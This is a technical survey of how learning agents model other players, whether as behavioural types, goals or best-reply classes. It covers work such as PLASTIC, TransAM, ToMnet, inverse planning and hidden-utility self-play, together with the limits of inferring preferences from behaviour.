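In *On Convergence and Optimality of Best-Response Learning with Policy Types*, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2019) gave conditions under which such an agent learns to predict play accurately. They assumed that the other player keeps one type throughout, that this type is on the agent's list, that no candidate starts with a probability of zero, and that the agent uses the ordinary product form of the posterior. Then for any ε > 0 there is a time after which the true probability of every continuation that can occur lies between 1 − ε and 1 + ε times the probability the agent gives it. This extends Kalai and Lehrer's theorem to games whose state changes.

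The theorem guarantees correct predictions, but not that the agent will identify the correct type. Albrecht and colleagues give an example with two possible opponents that both cooperate after the agent cooperates. If the agent defects, one switches to permanent defection with probability 0.1 and the other with probability 0.5. Suppose the two types are equally likely at first, the agent defects once, and the opponent switches. The type with the 0.5 chance of switching now has a probability of 5/6, and this will never change because both types would only defect from then on. This is not a problem for the behavioural view, because the two types no longer differ in anything they will do. The difference would matter again if the agent met the same opponent in a new match.

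The product form fails if the other player's type changes during play. Suppose one type always plays A, another always plays B, and the player's type is drawn at random from these two at every step. Once the agent has seen both actions, both types have likelihood zero, because each rules out one of those actions, and the posterior is undefined. This matters in practice because people switch strategies, and Albrecht and Ramamoorthy had allowed for this in earlier experiments with human players.

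They therefore examine a *sum posterior*, which adds the probabilities that a type gave to the observed actions instead of multiplying them. It recovers the even split between the A player and the B player, but it can fail where the product form would converge on the true type. If the opponent always plays A and the candidate types are "always A" and "A or B with equal chance", each step adds 1 to the true type's score and 0.5 to the other's, so the posterior settles at 2/3 and 1/3 however long the game lasts.

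Albrecht and Ramamoorthy prove that the sum posterior learns the true distribution of types if two averages fall to zero over time. One measures how much the candidates overlap in the actions they choose, and the other how much they randomise. In the example these stay at 0.75 and 0.5. A designer can arrange low overlap, which Albrecht and Ramamoorthy recommend anyway because candidates that behave alike only waste computation. Low randomness is a more restrictive condition, since it suits opponents that experiment early and then settle down but not good poker players, who never stop randomising.

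When there are several other players, their types may also depend on one another. If two players always have opposite types, the sum posterior still gives each of the four combinations a probability of 1/4, although two of them never occur. A *correlated posterior* avoids this error by multiplying across players within each step before adding across steps. The computation it requires grows exponentially with the number of players.

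### When the true policy is missing from the list

All of these results assume that the list of candidate types includes the opponent's actual type, which is rarely a safe assumption about a stranger. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy show that a wrong list does not always prevent the agent from completing its task. In their example, the opponent alternates between left and right, starting with left, and the agent has to match the opponent's move once. The candidates are "always right" and "left, right, right, repeated", each of which predicts only about half of the opponent's moves correctly. Both correctly predict "right" for the second move, so the agent completes the task by then.

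If the list instead contains only the candidate "right, left, right, left", the agent always picks the opposite of the opponent's move and fails every time, though it expects to succeed. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy call a list *critical* if it can trap the agent in a cycle like this. Their remedy is to include a candidate that learns from the opponent's actual moves, so that the posterior can shift to that candidate as its predictions improve.

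For lists that are not critical, Albrecht and colleagues compare the agent with an ideal version that always knows every player's present and future types. If the agent only chooses actions that the ideal version might also choose, and neither discounts later success, both have the same chance of finishing the task. A stricter condition, *probabilistic bisimulation*, requires that the states can be sorted into groups so that the two versions move between groups with the same probabilities. Both then also have the same chance of finishing within any given number of steps. These guarantees apply to completing the task and don't extend to earning the most along the way. Checking whether they hold requires knowing the true types, so a designer can vet a list in simulation, but an agent can't do so while playing a stranger. For use during play, Albrecht and colleagues offer a statistical test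 of whether a candidate could plausibly have produced the actions observed so far.

### Reusing models of past teammates

The PLASTIC algorithm replaces the expert's list with experience. Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues, in *Making Friends on the Fly*, built it for an agent that has worked with other teams before and now joins a new one. It comes in two versions:

- PLASTIC–Model trains a decision tree for each past teammate, which predicts that teammate's next action from features of the situation. With a new team, it weights the trees by how well they predict and plans by simulating many continuations, drawing a teammate model for each.
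- PLASTIC–Policy learns a way of cooperating with each past team and then selects among these ready-made policies. Barrett and colleagues use it for simulated robot soccer, where positions are continuous and planning by simulation would be too hard.

An agent that relies on old teammates has to expect that none of its models is exactly right. Under Bayes' rule, a model that gives zero probability to a single observed action drops out for good, even if it predicted the previous ninety-nine perfectly, while a model that guesses at random survives. Barrett and colleagues therefore use a gentler update, the *polynomial weights* algorithm:

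new weight ∝ (1 − η × loss) × old weight, with loss = 1 − P(action | model).

The parameter η is at most 0.5, so a model loses no more than half of its weight for one bad prediction. If there are five possible moves, a random guesser has a loss of 0.8 at every step and, with η at 0.5, loses 40% of its weight each time. A good model that makes one bad prediction therefore soon recovers its lead. However, the weights converge more slowly when the true model is on the list. Barrett and colleagues expected the gentler rule to do better with unfamiliar agents, but the support they cite comes from informal tests.

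In tests, PLASTIC joined more than 40 unfamiliar teams in a pursuit game, in which a team of predators has to catch prey on a grid, and 7 in soccer. Many developers had written these teammates independently, without trying to make them alike. PLASTIC still found similarities between old and new teammates and used these similarities to adapt quickly. This is good evidence that patterns of behaviour recur often enough to be worth storing, at least among programs written for the same task. The soccer teammates reacted to the agent but did not learn from it over time, so their patterns stayed the same while the agent identified them.

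PLASTIC also assumes that the agent can see everything relevant. *RecBayes* (2025) describes two extensions that relax this assumption. BOPA identifies known teams from changes in the state when their actions are hidden. PO-GPL handles cases where the agent sees its teammates' actions but only part of the state.

### Compressing behaviour into a vector

A list of types leaves gaps between its entries, so neural versions of the behavioural view use a continuous space in which every point stands for a way of playing. As in ROA-Star's opponent model, an encoder compresses the agent's experience of the match so far into a vector, which the policy receives as an extra input. Unlike ROA-Star's, the decoder learns to predict the other player's actions or observations, which forces the encoder to keep whatever distinguishes one player's behaviour from another's.

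Work on this view follows the design of LIAM, introduced in *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020). LIAM's recurrent encoder receives only the agent's own observations and actions. Its decoder reconstructs the other agents' observations and actions, which are available in a training simulator, and is not used after training. LIAM needs the other agents' actions to affect what the agent observes. Otherwise, the encoder learns an average over the possible behaviours. *Controlling Type Confounding in Ad Hoc Teamwork with Instance-wise Teammate Feedback Rectification* (Xing, Gu and colleagues, 2023) describes MeLIBA as a similar approach. MeLIBA obtains its vectors from a sequential variational auto-encoder, whose encoder outputs a probability distribution over vectors instead of a single vector and can therefore represent uncertainty about the teammate.

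Wallace, Siddique and Cao (2025), in *TransAM*, replaced LIAM's recurrent encoder with a transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, which can look back directly at any earlier step within a fixed window. TransAM's training population consists of several fixed joint policies for the other agents. The modelling loss is

L = MSE(ô, o) + (average over the other agents of) CE(â, a),

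where o and a are the others' actual observations and actions, and ô and â are the decoder's predictions. MSE is the mean squared error. CE is the cross-entropy, which is large when the decoder gave the actual action a low probability. The agent learns its policy at the same time, by ordinary reinforcement learning.

Wallace and colleagues tested TransAM in a chase, a navigation task, the cooking game Overcooked and a foraging game. It matched or beat an "oracle" agent that received the others' observations and actions directly, and LIAM did about as well. The oracle had no label for the policy the others were following, so its returns are not a strict upper limit. An agent with no model of the others earned low to moderate returns.

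The same experiments complicate the claim that predicting actions is all an agent needs. Two rival methods trained to imitate the other agents often predicted actions better than LIAM did, yet LIAM earned significantly more. Changes to TransAM's own design also moved accuracy and return by different amounts in the navigation task:

| Version of TransAM | Return (higher is better) | Accuracy in predicting others' actions |
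|---|---|---|
| Full version | −48.76 | 85.7% |
| Reward, action and observation merged into one input | −48.94 | 78.7% |
| Average over the trajectory instead of the latest vector | −49.37 | 61.7% |
| Decoder predicts actions only, not observations | −49.93 | 72.1% |

Averaging over the trajectory lowered accuracy by 24 points but return by only about 1%. The version that predicted only actions had the lowest return of the four. These differences in return are small, and Wallace and colleagues give no error margins for them. The argument for the behavioural view also concerns perfect prediction. When prediction is imperfect, it matters which actions the model gets wrong, and an accuracy score weights all errors equally.

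### Habits in poker

*StratFormer* applies the idea to Leduc hold'em and gives the agent direct information about its opponent's habits. Fifteen of the network's 25 inputs at each decision are running frequencies of the opponent's folds, calls and raises, measured overall, in each betting round, and when facing or not facing a raise. Such counts are the oldest kind of opponent model. Albrecht and Stone trace them to Brown's fictitious play of 1951, in which each player assumes that the other's strategy matches the frequencies of its past actions.

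Training has two phases. At first the agent sticks to equilibrium play, apart from occasional random moves, while part of the network learns to predict the opponent's actions by minimising cross-entropy. Then the policy itself trains on

λ CE(equilibrium action probabilities, policy) + (1 − λ) CE(best reply, policy),

plus the prediction loss at a lower weight. λ depends on the training opponent's exploitability ε. It is 0.35 for an equilibrium player, falls in a straight line as ε rises, and reaches 0 at an ε of 0.40 big blinds per hand (the big blind is a standard betting unit). The network thus learns to attack weak opponents outright and to stay closer to safe play against strong ones.

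The prediction loss against opponents who randomise and hold hidden cards fell from 1.10, the loss from guessing evenly among three actions, to about 0.59. The typical probability given to the actual action therefore rose from 33% to about 55%.

Against twelve held-out opponents, *StratFormer* won an average of 0.106 big blinds per hand more than an equilibrium player did on the same deals. Most of this gain came from one "maniac" who raised constantly, against whom the gain was 0.821. Without that opponent, the average falls to about 0.04. Against equilibrium play, the agent did 0.05 worse. The test opponents were made the same way as the training opponents, by adding a bias to a computed equilibrium, so the result gives little evidence of how the agent would do against players with unfamiliar kinds of weakness.

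The worst loss, 0.171 per hand, came against a moderate "over-caller", who calls too often and rarely folds. *StratFormer* tentatively attributes this loss to too much bluffing. If so, the agent bluffed too much even though its inputs included the opponent's folding rate. The paper concludes that an accurate opponent model is not enough and that the policy must also learn to turn it into a counter-strategy.

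### Recovering a policy from unlabelled episodes

If a type is a rule that maps situations to actions, a good estimate of it should still hold when the situation changes. *Implicit Neural Representations of Individual Behavior* (Kang and Narasimhan, 2026) tested this with models that watch recorded behaviour and do not play. The training data mixes episodes from many policies, with no labels showing which policy produced each one. The only assumption is that the policy stays fixed within an episode.

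Kang and Narasimhan's method, Behavioral INR, trains one shared network that maps states to actions and gives each episode its own short vector, which adjusts the network's internal activity. For a new episode, the method freezes the shared network and runs 40 steps of optimisation to find the vector that best reproduces the observed actions. They then train a probe on the vectors, using policy labels for the first time.

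The tests are designed to catch shortcuts. A model might recognise a racing driver by the tracks he appears on, or by how often he brakes, without capturing his policy, which is how he responds to a given corner. The tests therefore hold the set of policies fixed and change which states or actions appear.

On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, all the methods identified the policy perfectly with the original, small dataset. With twenty times the data and unfamiliar states at test time, the probe's accuracy was 100% for Behavioral INR and between 50% and 76% for three methods that encode the history in a single pass. When Kang and Narasimhan swapped the training and test conditions, Behavioral INR scored 74% and the best of the other three scored 72%.

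In the harder Hopper test, the method that predicted actions most accurately was worse than Behavioral INR at identifying policies. Its median squared error was 0.31, against 0.40 for Behavioral INR. A method can use local regularities in the data to predict the next action without identifying the policy that produced it. Low prediction error is therefore weak evidence that an agent has identified a type, even when a type is defined as a pattern of behaviour.

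People were much harder to identify from their behaviour. With telemetry from 21 Formula 1 drivers, Behavioral INR identified the driver 19% of the time when trained on other circuits and tested on Monaco. When trained on Monaco and tested on the other circuits, it managed 5.3%, close to the 4.8% expected from guessing. The track was easier to identify from its vectors than the driver was. For chess players, with the same direction of shift, it reached 33%, while a method that encodes the history reached 51%. Kang and Narasimhan attribute the strength of such methods in chess to repeated positions and other shortcuts. Much of what these vectors capture about a person is tied to the conditions in which that person was observed.

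### Type confounding

Grouping players into types creates a further problem because players of the same type still differ. Xing and colleagues showed that an agent can identify a teammate's type correctly and still have learned the wrong response to it. They call this *type confounding*, a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every subgroup reverses when the subgroups are pooled.

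One of their examples uses real medical data. Treat "kidney-stone patient" as the type, and the choice of surgery as the agent's policy:

| Patients who recovered | Open surgery | Closed surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Open surgery works better for both kinds of patient but looks worse overall, because surgeons used it mostly on the harder cases. An agent that learns from the pooled record will prefer closed surgery for everyone. Similarly, an agent that practised a good policy mostly with difficult teammates will undervalue it.

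In symbols, let n stand for an individual teammate of type θ. Pooled experience measures how well a policy π does as

Σ P(success | π, n) P(n | π, θ),

where the last factor is the mix of individuals that the agent met while using π. A fair comparison would use P(n | θ), the same mix for every policy. The correction that Xing and colleagues propose, CTCAT, multiplies each piece of feedback by

w = P(π | θ) / P(π | θ, n),

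which is how often the agent uses π with the type as a whole, divided by how often it uses π with this individual. Surgeons chose open surgery for half of all patients but for only 24% of those with small stones, so each of those cases counts about double. Large-stone cases, 77% of which had open surgery, count about two-thirds. The reweighted recovery rates are 83% for open surgery and 78% for closed. CTCAT's learned estimates were 84% and 79%, while ordinary Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, arrived at 77% and 83% and so preferred the wrong operation.

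Xing and colleagues also ran a predator-prey game in which the agent observed a teammate and then chose one of four ready-made policies. They designed the game so that one policy was best with every teammate of the same type. When they skewed the training mix towards teammates with whom another policy also did well, LIAM, MeLIBA and the other baselines often switched to that policy, but CTCAT chose consistently. Watching the teammate for 15 steps instead of 5 raised most baselines' rate of correct choices by about 10 percentage points, but they remained roughly 40 points behind CTCAT because the extra evidence about the teammate did not correct the bias they had learned in training.

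A defender of the behavioural view could reply that these types were too coarse. If every distinct policy were its own type, there would be no variation within a type to cause confounding. But the agent would then have little experience with each type and could not apply what it had learned to a stranger, which is the purpose of having types. CTCAT keeps the coarse types and instead requires the agent to know, during training, which individual it is playing with. Developers who draw teammates from their own population can supply this information. CTCAT also assumes that the choice of individual is the only source of bias.

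The amount of bias to correct depends on how training selects the other agents. TransAM's training draws partners uniformly, regardless of what the agent is doing, so the mix of partners is much the same however the agent plays. AlphaStar's matchmaker favoured opponents that the current agent was losing to, so the mix of opponents depended on the agent's policy, which can introduce type confounding.

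## The view that a type is a goal

An estimate of a player's habits may stop being useful when the setting changes. For example, Kang and Narasimhan's method, trained at Monaco, could barely identify racing drivers elsewhere. The goal view holds that an agent should infer what the other agent wants, because a goal still predicts behaviour when the surroundings change. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005), in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, showed how an observer who has inferred an agent's goal can predict what the agent will do in new situations or under new constraints.

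A goal also takes less information to specify than a policy, so the observer has less to estimate. A policy for an 11-by-11 grid has to specify an action for each of up to 121 squares, for every arrangement of walls and objects. The goal "reach the pink object" specifies only the object, and the agent works out its actions by planning. But the observer then needs a model of how the other agent plans, and much of the dispute about goals is about where that model comes from.

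### Intentional and subintentional models

*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011; first published in 2005) puts habits and goals into a single formal model, the interactive POMDP. An ordinary POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) describes an agent that cannot see the full state of the world and keeps a probability for each possible state. In the interactive version, the agent keeps a probability for each combination of a world state and a model of the other agent.

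A *subintentional* model is a rule for behaviour with no goal behind it. In the simplest, every action is equally likely, and in another, each action has a fixed but unknown frequency. A finite state controller can also respond to what it observes by switching between a few internal states, as tit-for-tat does with two.

An *intentional* model attributes beliefs, preferences and capabilities to the other agent and assumes that it acts rationally on them. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi write such a type as

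θ = ⟨b, A, Ω, T, O, R, OC⟩.

Here b is the agent's belief, A is its available actions, and Ω is its possible observations. T describes how actions change the world, and O describes how the world produces observations. R describes what the agent finds rewarding, and OC describes how it adds up rewards over time. Together, these elements match Harsanyi's notion of a type.

Their example is a two-player version of the tiger game. One of two doors hides a tiger, and the other hides a prize. A player who opens the tiger's door loses 100 points, and a player who opens the other gains 10. A player can also give up 1 point to listen, and hears the growl from the correct side 85% of the time. Whenever either player opens a door, the tiger moves to a random side, so each player needs to predict when the other will open one.

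A subintentional model might record that the other player opens a door on one turn in three, while an intentional model can predict which turns. After one growl from the left, opening the right door has an expected value of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 points, which is worse than listening. After two, the probability that the tiger is on the left rises to 0.97, and the expected value of opening the right door rises to about 6.7 points. A player that looks one step ahead will therefore listen until one side leads by two growls. If the penalty for finding the tiger were only 20 points, the player would open a door after one growl. The intentional model can predict this change once the penalty is updated, but the subintentional model needs a new record of how often the player opens a door.

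Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi assume perfect rationality, so one mistake by a real opponent would rule out its true type. Their method also takes a lot of computation, because the other agent's beliefs may include beliefs about the first agent, which brings back Harsanyi's regress. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi stop the regress at a fixed level. With M models at each of l levels, the agent must solve on the order of M^l ordinary POMDPs, or about a thousand for ten models and three levels. It may still mispredict an opponent that reasons one level deeper.

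### Inverse planning

Cognitive scientists deal with slips by assuming that people plan well but not perfectly. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, model an observer who watches an agent move through a maze and runs a planner in reverse:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal).

This is Bayes' rule for types, with goals in place of policies. The planner supplies the likelihood. For each candidate goal g, it works out the value Q of every action a in situation s, and the observer assumes that

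P(a | s, g) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a, g)).

β measures how rational the observer assumes the agent to be. At β = 0, all actions are equally likely, and as β grows, the probability of the best action approaches 1.

Suppose a cook stands between an onion crate on the left and a tomato crate on the right, each step loses the cook 1 point, and β is 1. For a cook who wants onions, a step left is worth 2 points more than a step right, because it brings the crate one step nearer instead of one step further away. That makes it e², or about 7.4, times as likely. For a cook who wants tomatoes, the ratio is reversed. If these are the only two moves, one step left favours onions by 7.4 to 1, and two steps favour them by about 55 to 1. If both crates were on the left, the same steps would be no evidence of which one the cook wants. When somebody moves the crates, the observer keeps its posterior over goals and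 reruns the planner with the new layout.

People seem to reason in roughly this way. Baker and colleagues review experiments in which infants aged six to twelve months expected an actor to keep pursuing the same goal by the most efficient means after the environment changed. In their own three maze experiments, inverse planning fit adults' judgements well quantitatively. They stress that the method needs strong prior knowledge of which goals are possible, because many goals can lead to the same few steps.

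In *Too many cooks* (2020), Wang, Wu and colleagues used inverse planning to let agents coordinate without communication or joint training. Their cooks share a grid kitchen and a recipe with several sub-tasks, such as chopping the tomato. Each cook keeps a posterior over which cook is doing which sub-task, adopts the most probable allocation and plans its own part. Pairs of these cooks finished in 35.3 steps on average, while cooks who took the sub-task they could finish soonest needed 71.1.

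Less than half of that gain came from observing the partner. Cooks who never updated their beliefs from others' actions needed 37.6 steps, apparently because the prior alone was a good guide. It excluded sub-tasks that nobody could start yet and favoured those that the cooks could finish quickly. Cooks who updated from a uniform prior needed 50.4 steps. Observation helped more in teams of three, where it reduced the average from 41.3 steps to 34.5. The goals in this kitchen are also short-lived. Wang and colleagues reset the prior whenever a sub-task is completed or a new one becomes possible, so the posterior is an estimate of what a partner is doing now and is little help in identifying what kind of partner it is.

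### Using one's own policy as the planner

An agent that has learned to pursue goals already has something like a planner in its own policy. Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built Self Other-Modeling, or SOM, on this idea. A SOM agent's network takes in the state of the game, the agent's own goal and an estimate of the other player's goal, and returns action probabilities. To update the estimate, the agent runs the same network from the other player's position with the two goals swapped. It then adjusts the estimate, usually ten times per move, to make the action the other player took more probable.

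One of the tests is a game in which two players collect coins of three colours. Each player has a colour as its goal and cannot see the other's. Both receive the same reward at the end,

R = (coins of one player's colour)² + (coins of the other's colour)² − (coins of the third colour)²,

counting the coins that either of them picked up. Raileanu and colleagues compared SOM with two agents that learned to predict the other player's next action. These predictors were right about half the time, with five actions to choose from, yet they collected as many coins of the harmful third colour as of their partner's colour. SOM collected significantly more of its partner's colour.

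The coin game violates the behavioural view's assumption that other players matter only through their actions, because the reward depends directly on the partner's goal. Even if two partners made identical moves, the agent might need to pick up different coins with each.

The second game is a fairer test of the behavioural view, because an opponent's goal matters there only through the opponent's actions. Two players compete for scarce ingredients, and each earns a point for completing its own secret recipe. SOM won about 75–80% of games and lost about 15–20% against the action predictors and against an agent with no model of its opponent. An agent that knew its opponent's true recipe beat SOM by a wide margin.

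In a third game, one player must stand on a switch to hold open the door to the other's goal. SOM's lead was smaller there, partly because an agent has to learn both roles before it can use its own policy to model its partner's. Across the three games, SOM correctly identified the other player's goal and kept that answer until the end in roughly 60–80% of episodes.

Besides modelling goals, SOM had the advantage of starting with a list of the possible goals. It also assumed that the other player would act as it would with the same goal, and the test games suited both the list and the assumption. Raileanu and colleagues left to future work partners who differ from the agent and partners it first meets at test time. If a clumsy partner stepped away from the orange coins by mistake, a SOM agent would treat the step as evidence that the partner wanted another colour.

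### ToMnet

Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, trained an observer that has no built-in planner and must learn from examples how agents behave. Their system, ToMnet, does not play. It watches an agent in several past episodes and then predicts its behaviour in a new one, using three networks:

- The character net turns each past episode into a vector and adds these vectors together to form a *character embedding*.
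- The mental-state net summarises what the agent has done so far in the current episode.
- The prediction net combines both summaries with the current state. It predicts the agent's next action, which object the agent will end up consuming, and how often it will visit each square, with later visits counting for less.

All the agents moved around small grids in which the researchers placed walls and objects at random. The populations differed in how their members varied.

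| Agents that ToMnet watched | How they differed | What the character embedding separated |
|---|---|---|
| Random movers | Fixed probability of each action | How often they had taken each action |
| Optimal planners | Rewards for four objects | Preferred object |
| Agents trained by deep reinforcement learning | Sight, memory and preferred object | Sight and memory, and preferred object where behaviour revealed it |

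Each planner had its own rewards for the four objects, usually with nearly all of the reward on one object. With only two numbers per embedding, the planners' embeddings formed visible groups by preferred object. This happened even when ToMnet was trained only to predict the next action, without access to the planners' rewards.

Rabinowitz and colleagues then gave a fifth of the planners a large penalty for moving, so these generally went to whatever was closest. ToMnet could often distinguish them from the other planners after a single episode. If an agent had made a long trip to the orange object, ToMnet predicted that it would go to orange again from anywhere in a new maze. If the agent had taken the nearest object, ToMnet predicted that it would again take something nearby. It had learned to weigh an agent's preferences against its penalty for moving, as inverse planning does.

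The third population had 120 agents for training and another 120, created from new random seeds, for testing. Some were blind but had a memory, some could see the squares around them but had no memory, and some had both. When the researchers limited how much information the embedding could hold, two of its dimensions encoded which of these three kinds an agent was, and two encoded its preferred object. The embeddings of blind agents did not specify a preferred object, because those agents could not act on a preference. The embedding also separated the agents without memory into two groups that Rabinowitz and colleagues had not known about, those that followed walls by the left-hand rule and those that used the right-hand rule.

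Wall-following is a habit, as are the action frequencies of the random movers. ToMnet's embeddings therefore captured whatever differences between members of the population helped to predict them. These differences were goals only when the members had different goals. Because the maze changed and a planner's favourite object moved every episode, a habit such as "usually goes left" was a poor prediction of what the planner would do. If the maze had always been the same, habits and goals would have predicted equally well.

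An agent's goals predict its actions only in combination with its beliefs, and ToMnet also partly learned to account for beliefs. In one version of the maze, the objects sometimes swapped places when the agent reached an intermediate target. An agent that could not see the swap kept heading for the place where it had last seen its favourite object. ToMnet received the whole maze as input but still predicted that agents would react less to swaps outside their field of view, even when its training had included no swaps. However, it underestimated how sharp the limit of their vision was.

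These results show that a general-purpose network can learn to infer goals when it is trained to make predictions. ToMnet did not play a game that its predictions could help it win, and Rabinowitz and colleagues suggest as a next step placing it inside an agent that must act.

### Partners defined by their rewards

Developers can also use goals to build a population of training partners. A common method for cooperative games is to train many pairs of agents by self-play, then train a final agent to cooperate with all of them. The pairs may develop different conventions, but they all pursue the official score. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) describes a failure of this method in an Overcooked kitchen where onion soup is quicker to make than tomato soup. Every partner in the standard pool made onion soup. The final agent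 therefore put onions into the pot even when its partner was filling it with tomatoes, which produced worthless mixed soups.

Their method, hidden-utility self-play or HSP, gives some partners a private reward,

R(s, a₁, a₂) = w · φ(s, a₁, a₂),

where φ records game events, such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup, and w is a list of randomly chosen weights. Each such partner learns to maximise its private reward alongside a teammate that maximises the official score. Yu and colleagues discard partners that behave too much alike and combine the rest with partners trained for the official score, which gives a pool of 36. The final agent trains for the official score with partners drawn from this pool. As in AlphaStar's training, only the value function receives extra information, in this case the identity of the biased partner.

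Yu and colleagues tested the final agent with scripted partners that were not in the pool. The table compares its average score with that of the best of three methods whose pools contained only partners trained for the official score.

| Kitchen and scripted partner | Best rival method | HSP |
|---|---|---|
| Distant Tomato: only puts tomatoes in pots | 23.3 | 277.9 |
| Distant Tomato: puts in tomatoes and delivers soup | 180.4 | 234.6 |
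| Many Orders: only puts tomatoes in pots | 282.6 | 317.8 |
| Many Orders: puts in tomatoes and delivers soup | 329.1 | 324.5 |
| Counter Circuit: leaves dishes on counters | 57.2 | 78.5 |
| Asymmetric Advantages: puts in onions and delivers soup | 298.5 | 300.1 |

HSP gained most with partners whose preferences were absent from the standard pool, and little or nothing with partners whose preferences suited the official score.

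In a study with 60 volunteers, people who played freely with the agents ranked HSP the most helpful. In Distant Tomato, it was the only agent that correctly added tomatoes to a pot already partly filled with them, on average 1.41 times per game. It also scored 382.5 with people in Many Orders, where no rival exceeded 323.5, but much of that lead may have come from using the middle of three pots, which the rivals mostly neglected. An agent can do that without knowing what its partner wants.

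The experiments did not test whether the HSP agent infers its partners' goals. Yu and colleagues prove that for any fixed policy, some private reward makes that policy part of an equilibrium. They also note that one policy can be optimal for many different rewards, so random rewards often produce near-duplicate partners. They remove these by comparing how the partners behave. The rewards thus serve to generate varied behaviour, and an agent could adapt to all of it by tracking partners' habits without inferring their goals.

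### Intentions as labelled concepts

Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, make the inference explicit. Their method also uses random private rewards to build a pool of partners for Overcooked, and then sorts the partners by how well they work with one another's teammates. For two trained pairs A and B, the similarity is

s(A, B) = [J(A, B) + J(B, A)] / [J(A, A) + J(B, B)],

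where J(A, B) is the score when the first player of pair A works with the second player of pair B. A clustering algorithm groups similar pairs, and a separate policy learns a best reply to each group.

The agent chooses among these policies during a game by predicting its partner's intentions as labelled concepts, such as "pick up an onion from the pile" or "put an onion in the pot". Ni and colleagues train a prediction network on each group of partners and a general one on all the partners. At every step, the agent uses the policy for the group whose network's predictions have been closest to the general network's so far.

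With ten held-out partners, this method matched or beat a single best-reply agent in six of seven kitchens when players could see everything, and in all seven when they could not. In a harder test in one kitchen, its lead grew as the training pool expanded from 5 partners to 75. Removing either the grouping of partners or the inference step lowered the average score.

The networks predict a modest sort of intention. Each moment is labelled with the next thing the partner will do with the "interact" button, which picks up, puts down and delivers items, so a partner's "intention" changes every few seconds. When Ni and colleagues replaced their 44 concepts with the game's six basic actions, the average score fell only slightly. These results support inferring which group a partner belongs to, but they hardly show whether that inference should be based on goals or habits.

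A smaller experiment in the same work is a problem for the goal view. One player, Alice, sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four signals, and another, Bob, must guess the number from the signal. Each pair that trains together settles on its own code. Every Alice wants to be understood, so a new Bob can't work out her code from her goal. He has to learn it from the numbers revealed after each round. In games that depend on convention, policy-based types therefore capture differences between players who share a goal.

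### Why behaviour does not determine a goal

A more general objection is that no amount of behaviour can reveal what an agent wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat a policy π as the joint product of a reward function R and a planner p, which turns rewards into actions well or badly:

p(R) = π.

For any policy and any reward function, some planner would produce that policy from that reward function. A partner that fetches onions may want onions and plan well. It may also hate onions and always choose the worst plan by its own reward function. Or it may want nothing and have a planner that produces the same behaviour whatever the reward. Moving the onions will not expose the partner that hates them, because it will again choose the worst plan and fetch them.

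Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation does not help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and the planner. Reversing the sign of both takes almost no extra code, so the onion-hater is about as simple as the onion-lover. The partner that wants nothing is among the simplest explanations. They argue, but do not prove, that a description of a real person's preferences and biases would be longer, because it must specify how strong each bias is.

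An agent that only needs to predict its partner can safely confuse the onion-hater with the onion-lover, since the two behave identically. The error matters when the agent's reward depends on the partner's goal, as in the coin game, or when a developer wants a machine to give people what they actually want.

A partner that wants nothing could still walk left out of fixed habit. Only an observer who assumes that the partner plans sensibly can predict that it will walk right after the onions move. The advantage of describing a partner by its goal rather than by a habit therefore comes largely from this assumption.

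### What a known population adds

Agents that train against a population need not consider every conceivable planner. Armstrong and Mindermann express the missing ingredient as a sum over planners,

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p),

which has no definite value until somebody specifies P(p), the probability of each planner. A training population supplies it. ToMnet's planners all pursued their rewards competently, so an agent that crossed the maze to reach the pink object almost certainly preferred it. Armstrong and Mindermann say that inferring preferences takes assumptions that observation alone cannot justify, and the developers of a population can make such assumptions true by construction.

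Some uncertainty about goals remains even then. ToMnet could not infer its blind agents' preferences, and several of the private rewards in HSP led to the same policy. But an agent that trains with the population can learn which goals are hard to distinguish from its members' behavior, so it does not have to consider every possible reward function.

Treating a type as a goal helps more with a stranger who plans as the training population does. ToMnet did well with its 120 held-out agents, but they came from the same training procedure as the agents it had learned from, with the same four objects to prefer. In an earlier test with random movers, it predicted new agents better when they came from the species it had trained on. HSP's success with the scripted tomato cook shows that a stranger's policy can be new as long as a similar preference appeared in training. However, HSP relies on a hand-chosen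 list of events that a partner might care about, so its training doesn't cover a person who cares about something else.

People are harder still, because their mistakes follow patterns. The formula with β treats errors as random noise, which averages out over many actions. Armstrong and Mindermann note that repeated errors can distort an inference that relies on this assumption. To an observer who assumes sensible planning, a player who keeps forgetting that a soup is ready looks like one who does not want to deliver soup. Failed predictions can show that the observer's estimate is wrong, but not whether the mistake is about the player's goal or about how the player plans. A teammate whose only goal is the game's score may not need to know which, since it should deliver the soup itself in either case.

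## The view that agents keep only what changes their best reply

According to the best-reply view, an agent trained for reward learns only those differences between opponents that change its own best action. The view generalises from cases like the undelivered soup, in which a teammate should do the same thing whatever the reason for its partner's behaviour. Opponents' goals and patterns of behaviour matter to the agent only so far as they affect that action, so two opponents who behave quite differently can count as one type if the agent should treat them alike.

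### When telling two types apart earns nothing

Suppose an agent faces an opponent of type A, B or C and chooses between two replies in every round. Reply x earns 1 against A and B and 0 against C. Reply y earns 0 against A and B and 1 against C. Under the agent's posterior, the expected reward is 1 − P(C) for x and P(C) for y, so the agent should play y if P(C) is above one half and x if it is below. If P(C) is 0.3, the expected reward for x is 0.7 however the remaining probability is split between A and B, so learning which of the two it faces would not increase the agent's reward.

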